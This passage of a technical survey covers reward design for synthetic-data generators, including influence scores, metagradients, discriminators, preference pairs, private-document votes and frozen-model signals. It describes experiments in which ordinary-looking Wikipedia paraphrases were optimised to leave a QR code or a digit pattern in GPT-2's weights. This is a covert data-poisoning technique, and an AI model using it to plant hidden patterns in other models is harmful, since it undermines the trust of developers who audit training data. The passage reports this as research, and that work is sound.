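| HellaSwag | 35.71 | 78.08 | 83.00 | 78.71 |
| DROP | 45.73 | 65.42 | 62.53 | 80.73 |
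| **Medicine** | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.97 | 56.97 | 60.51 | 60.39 |
| SuperGPQA | 28.06 | 38.28 | 35.28 | 37.16 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.36 | 10.81 | 14.41 | 7.21 |
| HealthBench | 70.06 | 74.82 | 80.38 | 87.70 |
| PubMedQA | 65.90 | 80.70 | 85.40 | 65.70 |
| MedQA | 51.45 | 58.75 | 58.75 | 57.09 |

*Optimsyn* improved the base model on all twelve benchmarks. It beat every other dataset on four, tied for the best on MedQA and trailed the best on the other seven. The best dataset varied by benchmark, but *Optimsyn* had the highest average in both fields, with 51.7 per cent in the humanities and 53.4 in medicine. The next-highest averages were 49.5 and 51.5.

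*Optimsyn* claims a relative gain of 27.2 per cent on the humanities version of Humanity's Last Exam, but the scores in its table, 5.70 and 7.85, give 37.7 per cent. The second score should probably be 7.25, which would make the claim right. Every other score in that row corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 193, as 7.25 does (14 correct) and 7.85 does not. The gain would then be three questions. By the same reasoning, the medical version has 222 questions and the gain there was one.

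The MedQA result has a more serious problem. *Optimsyn* computed its medical rewards on the 1,273 official MedQA test questions and also reports MedQA as a benchmark. The learner never trained on these questions, but the policy learned to write rubrics that lead to lower loss on them. MedQA accuracy is therefore a validation score, and the gain of 7.3 points is not evidence that the method works on new questions. However, the paper's overlap check found no identical questions between its validation set and MedQA, which makes sense only if the reported score came from a different set of MedQA questions. The problem does not affect the other five medical results. It also does not affect the humanities results, because their validation questions came from the development set of MMLU-Pro and the reported scores came from the test sets.

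These comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from the influence reward, because the datasets also differ in their source texts and in the models that wrote them. A more useful experiment changed only the reward. The average over the six medical benchmarks was 53.4 per cent with influence as the reward and 50.1 with the best alternative, a combination of ratings for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Without MedQA the averages are 52.3 and 49.7, so most of the advantage remains. *Optimsyn* also compared its method with *Montessori-Instruct*, using the same 30-billion-parameter generator for both. Its method scored higher on five of the six medical benchmarks but lower on MedQA, the one it had optimised for, with 52.1 per cent against 54.7. This is some evidence that its gains on the other benchmarks do not come from fitting the MedQA questions.

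To check whether influence predicts accuracy, *Optimsyn* drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic examples, computed each subset's overall influence and fine-tuned a model on it. Subsets with higher influence generally gave higher accuracy. A fitted curve explained 57 per cent of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$) for the smaller subsets and 54 per cent for the larger ones. The curve flattened at high influence. The relationship may not hold for a policy trained to maximise influence, because random subsets of one pool are fairly similar to each other and the policy may produce data unlike any of them.

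The number of validation questions made a large difference. With 100 random questions, the medical average was 46.7 per cent, barely above the untrained model's 45.3. With 800 it reached 53.3, about the same as with all 1,273. Choosing 100 questions to cover many skills gave 50.5. The hospital has 150 validation patients, so it should at least make sure they include the main kinds of readmission.

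### Backpropagating through the learner's training

Both of these methods estimate the effect of a single training step. A metagradient follows an example's effect through the learner's whole training run. If $w_i$ is the weight that multiplies the loss on example $i$, with all weights equal to 1 during training, and $\Phi$ is the final score, the example's reward is

$$r_i=\left.\frac{\partial\,\Phi(\mathcal A(w,D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

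Storing all the learner's intermediate states would take too much space. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, store only some of them and rerun parts of training to reconstruct the rest. For 1,000 training steps, their method can work with about 30 stored states and as much computation as four training runs.

Dataset Policy Gradient, the method of Thrush and colleagues, works because generating an example slightly more often has nearly the same effect as giving it slightly more weight. If the hospital's generator produced records of kidney patients 1 per cent more often, the classifier would change in about the same way as if the dataset stayed the same but each of those records had a weight of 1.01.

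The two changes are not identical. They give the learner the same average gradient, but the random variation around that average differs. Thrush and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. Their reward gives a policy gradient that differs from the true one by at most an amount of order

$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta T},$$

where $\eta$ is the learner's learning rate, $B$ its batch size and $T$ its number of training steps. The approximation is best with small steps, large batches and short training. A larger batch does nothing to reduce the second term, which becomes ten times larger if the learner trains for 100 times as many steps.

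The proof assumes that the learner trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on random batches and that its loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped). Small changes to the generator's weights must change its output probabilities smoothly. The final score must be bounded and must not change abruptly with the learner's weights, and the learner's gradients must vary at least a little in every direction. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, though logistic regression could. The experiments also used Adam and GRPO, while the theorem covers SGD and a plain policy gradient. The theorem explains why the method is reasonable but does not guarantee the results that Thrush and colleagues obtained with language models.

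### Experiments with metagradient rewards

Every experiment prompted the generator to paraphrase English Wikipedia articles. The prompt did not include the real goal, so the generator could learn it only from the rewards.

One goal was to improve the learner's predictions of German, Spanish, French or Italian text. After 120 updates, the generator wrote in the right language in all four cases. It picked up the storytelling style of the Spanish validation texts before it switched to Spanish. With a simpler reward, the probability that a text was in the target language, the generator wrote Spanish but soon began endlessly repeating a few words, including "año" (year).

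Thrush and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the learner on 10 million tokens from each generator. The table gives their perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on held-out text.

| Training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Generator with one reward per dataset | 132.0 | 228.6 | 96.7 | 138.4 |
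| Generator with SGD metagradients | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Generator with Adam metagradients | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Real text in the target language | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

One reward per dataset was almost useless. With SGD metagradients, the generator did not learn to write in the right language, but its data still helped the learner considerably. The real texts in the last row are the roughly 2,320 examples that Thrush and colleagues used to compute the rewards. Training the learner directly on them worked better than using them to train a generator, as was also true of the 100 labelled photographs in *Meta-Sim*.

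The experiment with the 32-character identifier shows how a reward for each text can gradually lead a generator to produce something it has never written. Early in training, the generator wrote ordinary summaries. By step 109, a sample consisted of zeros and hyphens in the layout of an identifier. A sample from step 159 contained several of the right fragments, and one from step 209 began with a complete identifier, followed by unrelated algebra. Text that resembles the identifier even slightly helps the learner predict it, so partial successes earn higher rewards. When the learner was trained with SGD, the generator made no progress.

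In their largest experiment, Thrush and colleagues tried to place a picture in the weights of the learner, GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. They chose a block of 21 by 21 weights. Each weight represented one pixel, which was black or white depending on whether training had raised or lowered that weight. The generator wrote 98,304 texts for each update and trained for 200 updates, nearly 20 million texts in all. When GPT-2 trained on the final generator's paraphrases, the changes in its weights formed a QR code that a phone could scan. They ran this experiment only once.

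A smaller version used a 6-by-7 picture of the number 67. The first run came close, and a second run with different articles got all 42 pixels right. The texts still looked like ordinary, if somewhat careless, paraphrases of Wikipedia, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that they would leave a pattern in a model's weights. Likewise, the hospital could not tell everything a model would learn from its artificial patients by reading them.

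However, when the goal was to shrink the weights in GPT-2's output layer, the generator was writing gibberish by step 48.

Nearly all these experiments worked only with Adam, even though Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD. With SGD and a single training step, the metagradient reduces to the dot product at the start of this section, so the simplest kind of influence score was not enough here. One possible reason is that Adam's first step moves every weight by almost the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. Counting one example more heavily can then change the step much only where the gradients of the whole batch nearly cancel, which a simple dot product doesn't take into account.

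### When the estimate stops predicting a full training run

Exact influence can be very accurate for small changes to the data. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random 1 per cent subsets from the training data of Gemma-2B, a language model, and retrained it. Losses predicted from metagradients had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier approximations did no better than chance. For the hospital, 1 per cent would be 20 of its 2,000 artificial patients. A generator's output can change far more than that during training, which is a good reason to recompute the scores at every update, as Thrush and colleagues do.

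Ilyas and Engstrom also kept the initial weights and the order of the data fixed. Normally these vary from run to run, and no method can predict their effect on the result from the data. A metagradient from one run may therefore assign high values to examples that happened to help in that run. Averaging over several runs would reduce this problem but take more computation.

The learner's training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gives infinite or useless metagradients. They got better ones by widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its output, with little loss of accuracy. On two benchmarks, models trained on data selected with metagradients scored slightly higher than models trained on data selected with LESS (36.7 against 35.2 per cent, and 42.5 against 41.8 per cent). *Optimsyn*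 takes its influence formula from LESS. Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting, since they were adjusting 270,679 example counts to suit only a handful of target examples.

Repetition causes a different kind of error. Suppose that $n$ very similar diabetic patients lower the validation loss by $0.2\,(1-0.9^n)$. The first lowers it by 0.02, and fifty together lower it by almost 0.2. If each patient's influence is estimated separately on the initial learner, each gets a score of 0.02, and the total of 1.0 is about five times the true benefit. A metagradient taken after training on all fifty underestimates the benefit instead. Each patient now adds only about 0.0001, because the classifier has already learned the same thing from the other 49, and the total is less than 0.01. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence scores may miss this kind of redundancy, where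 only removing a whole group has a measurable effect. Retraining on the complete dataset, as SOAR does, measures the group's actual value.

An example's value also changes as the learner improves. In *Montessori-Instruct*, the share of examples that lowered the reference loss fell as the learner trained. *Optimsyn* takes its gradients from a learner that has trained for only one short epoch, so its scores may overvalue examples that teach what the learner would soon have learned anyway. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) deals with this by waiting until the learner stops improving, updating the generator to suit the learner at that point, and repeating the process.

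A short estimate misses more for some goals than for others. In the language experiments, rewards based on a single training step produced data that still worked over 10 million tokens. Spanish text helps a model predict Spanish at almost any stage of training. For the picture of 67, Thrush and colleagues always tested the generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps, and only rewards that covered all 96 steps produced a perfect picture. Later steps can easily undo a change to one weight.

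An example can have high influence without containing what the learner needs. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximate methods for estimating influence by retraining small language models on controlled selections of text. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. A generator rewarded for influence may therefore learn to produce examples whose benefit is hard to explain, and these are difficult to distinguish from examples that score highly because of errors in the estimate.

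The safest approach is to use influence for the search and real training runs to check the results. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, where they used a one-step version of Dataset Policy Gradient and fine-tuned a model on each candidate dataset before deciding which to keep. The hospital could train its tree-based classifier on a new batch of patients after every few updates, which would take only seconds. If influence kept rising while the classifier's score did not, the hospital would know that the estimate was no longer reliable.

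## Rewards that stand in for the learner's score

Most projects that train a data generator with PPO don't train a learner until the search is over, mainly because PPO needs so many rewards. RLSyn, the generator of patient records from *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation*, trained for 30,000 epochs with batches of 384 records on its smaller dataset. Even with one batch per epoch, that comes to 11.5 million rewards. The hospital's classifier trains in about a second, so training it once for each reward would take about 133 days.

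A substitute reward can score each record separately, whereas a training run gives one score for a whole dataset. Substitutes are also useful when data owners do not yet know what learner will use their data, or cannot let a developer read it. They measure how real an output looks, whether it follows a known pattern, how similar it is to private documents, whether a fixed classifier recognises it, or how frozen language models respond to it. Some projects, such as SynRL and DISCO-TAB, combine several measures.

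### Realism judged by a discriminator

A discriminator estimates the probability that a record is real. If it sees equal numbers of real and synthetic records and its estimates are perfect, its output for a record $x$ is

$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

Suppose kidney patients make up 30 per cent of the real records and 20 per cent of the synthetic ones. The discriminator scores kidney patients 0.6 and everyone else 0.47, so a generator rewarded with these scores produces more kidney patients. If it overshoots to 40 per cent, a retrained discriminator scores them 0.43 and their share falls again. Without retraining, the reward for kidney patients would stay at 0.6 and the generator would learn to produce only kidney patients.

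RLSyn repeats the following steps:

1. The generator turns 128 random numbers into a probability for each yes-or-no column and a mean and variance for each numerical column. It draws a patient record from these, and also predicts the reward that the record will earn.
2. The discriminator estimates the probability that the record is real, and this is the reward.
3. The advantage is the reward minus the prediction. The prediction depends on the random numbers but not on the values drawn, so it is a valid baseline. RLSyn then subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation.
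4. PPO makes two or three passes over the batch and clips each record's probability ratio to between 0.9 and 1.1. The ratio covers the whole record, which is a stricter limit than clipping cell by cell.
5. The same update improves the reward predictions, adds an entropy bonus for varied records and applies a mean-matching penalty. This penalty is the squared distance between the averages of the numerical columns in the synthetic batch and in the real data.
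6. The discriminator trains for three to five steps on fresh real and synthetic records. A further penalty keeps its estimates from changing sharply near real records, which helps to prevent overfitting.

The mean-matching penalty turned out to be optional. Its tuned weight was 0.2 on the smaller dataset and zero on the larger one.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains a generator against a discriminator, but it backpropagates through the discriminator into the generator. The GAN's generator therefore gets more information per record: it learns how to change each value to make the record look more real, whereas RLSyn's generator learns only how real the whole record looked. However, the GAN needs an approximation for yes-or-no columns, and its gradient can vanish when the discriminator becomes too good. RLSyn standardises its advantages, so they stay the same size even if every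 record scores close to zero. But they also stay the same size when the records are nearly perfect and their scores differ only by noise, a weakness GRPO shares when datasets are similar.

RLSyn retrains its discriminator against the generator, as a GAN does, so the reward keeps changing. The RLSyn paper's claim that the method avoids the unstable adversarial training of a GAN is therefore only partly true. PPO does limit how much the generator can change between discriminator updates.

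The experiments used 180,746 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, with 1,486 columns, and 4,537 days of measurements on 1,067 people from AI-READI, a diabetes study. The baselines were the GAN EMR-WGAN and the diffusion model EHRDiff. The table gives the AUC that classifiers trained on each generator's records achieved on real test data.

| Generator | Death within a year (MIMIC-IV) | Type 2 diabetes (AI-READI) |
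|---|---|---|
| EMR-WGAN | 0.764 | 0.747 |
| EHRDiff | 0.906 | 0.871 |
| RLSyn | 0.902 | 0.873 |

RLSyn was clearly better than the GAN and about as good as the diffusion model. On AI-READI it also leaked less than the diffusion model, with a membership-inference AUC of 0.544 against 0.601. The researchers used the learner's score to tune RLSyn, not as PPO's reward. For each dataset, they tried 20 configurations and kept the one whose records trained the best classifier. They tuned EHRDiff in the same way, but left EMR-WGAN untuned on MIMIC-IV. The hospital could do the same with only 20 validation scores.

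*P-TA* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a discriminator to train language models that write table rows as text, in phrases such as "Age is 49". It fine-tunes GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on real rows and then applies PPO. The reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a row is real, with a KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The datasets cover travel customers, US census incomes and home-equity loans (HELOC). The most informative baseline is GReaT, which fine-tunes the same language models without PPO.

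Yang and colleagues report that training on their synthetic data improves accuracy by about 4 per cent, but they got this figure by training classifiers on real rows and testing them on synthetic ones. That test shows whether the synthetic labels fit the patterns in the real data, but it does not measure utility. They measure utility in their appendix with the AUC of classifiers trained on synthetic rows, averaged here over three kinds of classifier.

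| Data and language model | Without PPO | With PPO | Real rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, GPT-Neo | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Travel, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Income, GPT-Neo | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Income, GPT-2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| HELOC, GPT-Neo | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| HELOC, GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

PPO lowered the average in four of the six comparisons. The one large gain was on the income data and came almost entirely from logistic regression, which rose from 0.54 to 0.87, while the decision tree and the random forest each gained 0.01. Logistic regression scored only 0.58 when trained on the real rows, so something was probably wrong with the fitting.

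PPO training rewarded realism and improved it. A separate classifier could tell GPT-Neo's rows from real ones 88.5 per cent of the time after PPO, down from 91.3 per cent before. But when Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the synthetic rows, real test rows were less probable under it after PPO than before. They attribute this to overfitting the most common kinds of row.

If even a perfect discriminator cannot tell synthetic records from real ones, the synthetic data will train any learner as well as real data would. But a tiny loss of realism can make the data useless for training. Suppose half of the hospital's patients have low haemoglobin, and 30 per cent of them are readmitted as emergencies, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A generator gets the haemoglobin values right but marks a random 20 per cent of patients as readmitted. A perfect discriminator would classify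 only 55 per cent of records correctly, and the generator's average reward would be 0.492, against 0.5 for flawless data. Yet readmission is unrelated to haemoglobin in the synthetic records, so a classifier trained on them would have an AUC of 0.5, against 0.66 for one trained on real records.

The discriminator can also be too strict. If the generator wrote every haemoglobin value with an extra decimal place, the discriminator could reject every record, even though the extra digit would hardly affect the classifier.

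### Preference pairs built by rule

*ReTabSyn* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the link between features and outcome, which the random labels in this example destroy. The method copies a real row but changes the outcome, producing, for example, a chief executive who earns less than $50,000, and trains the generator to prefer the original. In other pairs, the copy changes one of two strongly correlated features. The paper gives the share of pairs that alter the outcome as 70 per cent in one place and half in another. The method doesn't use a discriminator to judge the rows because, according to the paper's conference summary, a separate judge tends to be unreliable when data are scarce.

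Although the paper's title mentions reinforcement learning, the method uses DPO. With PPO, the generator writes new rows, something scores them, and the update depends on the scores. With DPO, the pairs exist before training starts and the generator writes nothing during it. For an original completion $C$ and an altered one $R$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)}-\log\frac{\pi(R)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R)}\right]\right),$$

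where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. ReTabSyn adds a penalty if the original becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. The fine-tuning takes about three minutes on one GPU, compared with an hour for training the base generator. However, DPO can only correct the kinds of mistake that someone thought to put into the pairs. PPO can respond to whatever mistakes the generator actually makes, provided that the reward detects them.

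Lin and colleagues justify their emphasis with a theorem from earlier work. The loss in performance from training on synthetic data is at most

$$C_1\,d(P_X,\tilde P_X)+C_2\,\lVert\tilde\eta-\eta\rVert.$$

The first term measures how far the synthetic features are from the real ones, and the second measures how far the synthetic link between features and outcome ($\tilde\eta$) is from the real link ($\eta$). If the learner is flexible enough, $C_1$ becomes negligible, so the link matters most. But the theorem compares the best classifiers that could be trained on unlimited data. A classifier trained on 2,000 synthetic patients who are all over eighty would learn little about young patients, even if the labels were perfect.

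The experiments covered ten datasets, with as few as 32 real rows for training. ReTabSyn beat the other neural generators at every size, though SMOTE, which interpolates between real rows, nearly caught up when there were more data. In one test, Lin and colleagues trained on Americans in the census data and tested on people from other countries. Classifiers trained on ReTabSyn's rows had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.819 for GReaT's rows and 0.868 for real ones. They also retested P-TA, and its score was within 0.002 of GReaT's in all eight comparisons. That agrees with the mixed results in P-TA's appendix.

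Part of ReTabSyn's advantage comes from interpolated rows that it adds before training the generator. On the Wilt dataset, the AUC was 0.815 with these extra rows and no DPO. It rose to 0.821 with DPO on feature pairs only, and to 0.843 when every pair altered the outcome. Feature pairs preserved the correlations between columns better than outcome pairs did.

These pairs should raise the learner's score when the features nearly determine the outcome, because the altered label is then usually wrong. Readmission is much less predictable. Among patients with a 20 per cent risk, four of every five pairs train the generator to prefer "not readmitted" and one trains it to prefer the opposite. This would pull the generator away from the right probability even if it started there. With the published settings, the loss for these patients is lowest when the generator marks only about 0.4 per cent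 of them as readmitted, and training lowers the probability for anyone with a true risk below 29 per cent. If few of the hospital's patients have a higher risk than that, the synthetic table could end up with almost no readmissions. A short training run would stop before reaching this point, but the hospital should check the readmission rate in its synthetic data.

### Votes from private documents

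Doctors' notes may be too sensitive for a hospital to put into any language model. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train a generator, a 3-billion-parameter language model, without showing it any private text. The generator writes documents from prompts that contain only public information, such as topics and keywords. The private system uses an embedding model to turn every text into a vector, then measures how similar each synthetic document is to each private one. It caps the similarities, adds them up, adds random noise and divides by the number of private documents. Only the result leaves the system, as the reward.

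The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the results would be almost equally probable if any one document were missing. A number called ε sets how much the probabilities may differ, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The noise in each reward has standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma c\sqrt{s}}{p},$$

where $\sigma$ is a noise multiplier, $c$ the cap, $s$ the number of synthetic documents in a batch and $p$ the number of private ones. In the strictest setting for medical abstracts, $\sigma$ was 41.9 and $c$ was 0.5. With batches of 64, the standard deviation would be 0.002 for 75,000 private documents but 0.56 for 300. The second figure is larger than the highest possible similarity, so this method would not work for the hospital's 300 training records.

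Xu and colleagues measured utility by fine-tuning small language models on up to 2,000 synthetic documents and testing how often they correctly predicted the next token of real private text. The table gives the results for GPT-2 with ε = 1. Aug-PE is an earlier method that steers a frozen generator by repeated prompting and selection. The setup in the last row breaks the rule against showing private text to a model.

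| Training data | Medical abstracts | BBC news | Chat logs | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 33.0% | 33.5% | 33.0% | 24.0% |
| Aug-PE | 34.6% | 32.3% | 43.5% | 34.0% |
| DP-RFT | 36.8% | 33.9% | 45.0% | 33.4% |
| Private text, with differential privacy | 41.6% | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.1% |

Reinforcement learning helped most where the untrained generator's output was furthest from the private text, such as the chat logs and meetings. On BBC news it made little difference, and at two looser privacy settings the trained generator did slightly worse than the untrained one.

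Similarity is a reasonable substitute here because the learner's task is to predict the same kind of text. However, the average similarity has a flaw. If $e(d)$ is the vector for a synthetic document, $e_j$ the vector for private document $j$, and similarity is their dot product, then before capping

$$\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}e(d)\cdot e_j=e(d)\cdot\bar e.$$

The reward depends on the private documents only through their average, $\bar e$. Suppose half of the hospital's notes are about hearts and half are about kidneys, and the two kinds have a similarity of 0. A realistic note of either kind earns 0.5. A note whose vector lies halfway between the two kinds earns 0.71, even though doctors don't write notes like it. Capping each similarity at 0.5 doesn't help, because a realistic note then earns 0.25 and the mixture earns 0.5. Aug-PE avoids this problem by letting each private document vote only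 for the synthetic document closest to it.

DP-RFT counters the problem by setting the reward to zero if GPT-4o judges that a document does not follow its prompt well enough. This keeps the documents varied because the prompts cover different subjects. When Xu and colleagues removed the check, the documents' average similarity to the medical abstracts rose from 0.47 to 0.56, but GPT-2's accuracy fell from 38.3 to 36.9 per cent (both without privacy noise). The real abstracts have an average similarity of only 0.54, so the synthetic ones had become more typical than them. A stronger KL penalty did not fix this in early tests, and it kept the generator from getting closer to the private text.

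### A fixed classifier's verdict

Image generators often add things that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on photographs of skin lesions may draw a ruler when prompted for a melanoma with hairs, because dermatologists' photographs often contain one. *RL4Med-DDPO* (Saremi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to correct this. A fixed classifier checks each picture for six attributes: melanoma, ordinary mole, hair, gel bubbles, ink and ruler. The reward is the share of these that match the prompt. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing random noise in many steps. The method treats each step as an action, gives the reward after the last step and clips the updates as PPO does.

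The share of pictures that fully matched their prompts rose from 18 to 63 per cent. This figure is probably too high, since the measurement appears to use the same classifier as the reward. For pictures of melanoma with ink, the share rose only from 0.2 to 1.6 per cent. The real data contained four examples of this combination, and the generator could earn five sixths of the reward while leaving out the ink.

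Saremi and colleagues then added synthetic images to the real training set and trained new classifiers. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that were correct.

| Attribute | Real pictures only | With pictures from before RL | With pictures from after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
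| Ruler | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Ink | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Only the score for gel bubbles improved noticeably over training on real pictures alone. For rulers and ink, the original synthetic pictures made the classifier worse, and reinforcement learning removed most or all of the harm. That makes sense if the synthetic pictures' main fault was that they didn't match their labels. The table has no scores for melanoma, so it doesn't show whether the pictures help diagnose cancer.

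A fixed classifier provides a good reward as long as wrong labels are the main problem and it recognises the attributes correctly. If it labels every dark lesion a melanoma, the generator could earn a full reward by darkening ordinary moles, and a new classifier trained on those pictures would miss pale melanomas. Even without such an error, the reward does not favour the difficult cases from which a new classifier could learn most.

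### Signals from frozen language models

When the learner is a language model, the generator can get a reward from how that model responds to a text without changing its weights. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train a generator to write explanations. It sees both a problem and its solution, and explains how to get from one to the other. A frozen student then reads the problem and the explanation. The reward is

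$$r=\log p_{\text{student}}(\text{solution}\mid\text{problem, explanation})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term is high if the student assigns the solution a high probability after reading the explanation. On its own, it would reward an explanation that just repeated the solution. The KL term therefore compares the generator's word probabilities with those of the student, which is given the problem but not the solution. If "the answer is 4" appears abruptly in the explanation, the generator might give "4" a probability of 0.99 and the student 0.05, a divergence of about 2.9. In an explanation of 1,000 words, this would add only about 0.003 to the average, so both terms also include the value for the worst single word.

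Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with GRPO on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They fine-tuned students on its explanations and compared them with students trained on edited solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 39.2 per cent over three benchmarks before training, 46.6 after training on R1's solutions and 49.5 after training on the generator's explanations. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the corresponding scores were 53.2, 71.5 and 73.2.

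Cetin and colleagues also tested whether the reward predicts the learner's score. Before reinforcement learning, the generator wrote 16 explanations of each problem. The researchers ranked these by reward and trained 16 students, one on all the top-ranked explanations, one on all the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between rank and the students' performance was over 0.89. The student trained on the top-ranked set achieved 90 per cent of the improvement that R1's solutions gave, which works out at a score of about 45.9. Selecting good explanations therefore produced much of the benefit, and reinforcement learning added roughly 3.6 points.

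This reward should work well when the solution is long enough that only real understanding makes it likely, but a bad argument may be enough to make a short answer likely. For example, if the question is whether 91 is prime, a student might assign a high probability to the explanation "odd numbers this large usually have factors" and then to the answer "no". The explanation would earn a high reward and teach a false rule.

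A newly generated problem has no known solution to check, so some projects reward the generator for the problem's difficulty. In *QueST* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes eight programs for each new coding problem, and each program runs on the same set of test inputs. Difficulty is one minus the share of programs that give the most common output, averaged over the inputs. If the same six programs agree on every input, the difficulty is 0.25.

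Writing and running all these programs for each reward would make reinforcement learning too slow, so Hu and colleagues instead generated eight problems per prompt, kept the most difficult one and fine-tuned the generator on it. They had first checked this measure of difficulty by training students on sets of 3,000 problems. Students trained on the most difficult problems solved 39.3 per cent of a coding benchmark, compared with 36.3 per cent for random problems and 32.4 per cent for the easiest. In a later comparison with 20,000 problems, fine-tuning the generator raised the student's score from 36.1 to 37.9.

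Disagreement can also mean that a problem is badly written. If a problem calls for a sorted list of names without specifying whether capital letters come first, four programs might put them first and four might not. The problem would get a difficulty of 0.5, but it has no single right answer to learn. Filtering out programs that fail to run does not catch this, since all eight run. In SOAR's test of a difficulty reward, one of the three generators also produced nearly useless questions.

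*Ask to Distill* looks for problems on which a stronger teacher model could correct the student. It prepares questions for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and, at each word, learns from the probabilities that the teacher would have given to the next one. For the reward, both models are frozen. The student answers each question once, and each position $t$ in the answer gets the score

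$$s_t=\min\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},1\right)\omega_t.$$

$\delta_t$ measures how much the two models disagree about the next word, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale. $\omega_t$ is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's leading candidates. Suppose "add" and "multiply" are both leading candidates, but the student ranks "add" higher and the teacher ranks "multiply" higher. Disagreement and $\omega_t$ are both high, so the student can easily learn the correction. If the teacher instead gives nearly all of its probability to a word outside the student's leading candidates, $\omega_t$ is close to zero and so is the score, because the distillation step adjusts only those candidates.

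The question's reward is the sum of these scores divided by a power of the answer's length, minus penalties for long answers and for questions similar to others in the batch. GRPO then updates the generator. After training, the program filters its questions and removes near-duplicates. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks over three runs.

| Student | Before distillation | Questions from untrained generator | Real questions | Questions from trained generator | Teacher |
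|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 38.8 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 66.0 |

Training the generator added between 3.4 and 5.1 points over the questions it wrote before training. In three coding experiments it added 6.1, 6.2 and 1.4 points. This is some of the strongest evidence for a substitute reward, because the comparison keeps the distillation method the same and includes both an untrained generator and real questions. Choosing the real questions with the most disagreement did worse than the trained generator in every case. Removing $\omega_t$, the length deduction or the diversity deduction lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks tested. The frozen student did not seem to go out of date quickly, since repeating the process twice with the improved student raised the score on one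 coding task only from 40.5 to 41.0.

The reward should track the student's progress when the teacher's preferences are better than the student's. But the two models may also differ in style. If the teacher tends to begin sentences with "Therefore" and the student with "So", both words will be among the student's most likely choices, and a question that leads to many such sentences will earn a high reward. Distillation would then change how the student writes without helping it solve more problems.

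## Combining several measures in one reward

The hospital wants several things from its generator at once. The synthetic patients should train an accurate classifier, match the statistics of the real ones, include unusual cases and reveal nobody's record. PPO needs a single number for each output, so most projects add the measures together:

$$R=w_U U+w_F F+w_D D+w_P P$$

$U$ is utility, $F$ fidelity, $D$ diversity and $P$ privacy, and the weights $w$ add up to 1.

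### What a weight means

Suppose the hospital has two versions of its generator and cares only about utility and fidelity. Generator A has a utility of 0.82 and a fidelity of 0.70, and B has 0.79 and 0.85. With a weight of 0.8 on utility and 0.2 on fidelity, B has the higher reward, 0.802 to 0.796. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A has the higher reward, 0.808 to 0.796. A leads by 0.03 in utility and trails by 0.15 in fidelity, so the two rewards are equal when the utility weight $w$ satisfies $0.03w=0.15(1-w)$, which gives a weight of about 0.833.

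The two weights determine how much fidelity a gain in utility can offset. With weights of 0.8 on utility and 0.2 on fidelity, one point of utility offsets four points of fidelity. Choosing A over B gains three points of utility but loses fifteen of fidelity, or five for each point gained, so B has the higher reward.

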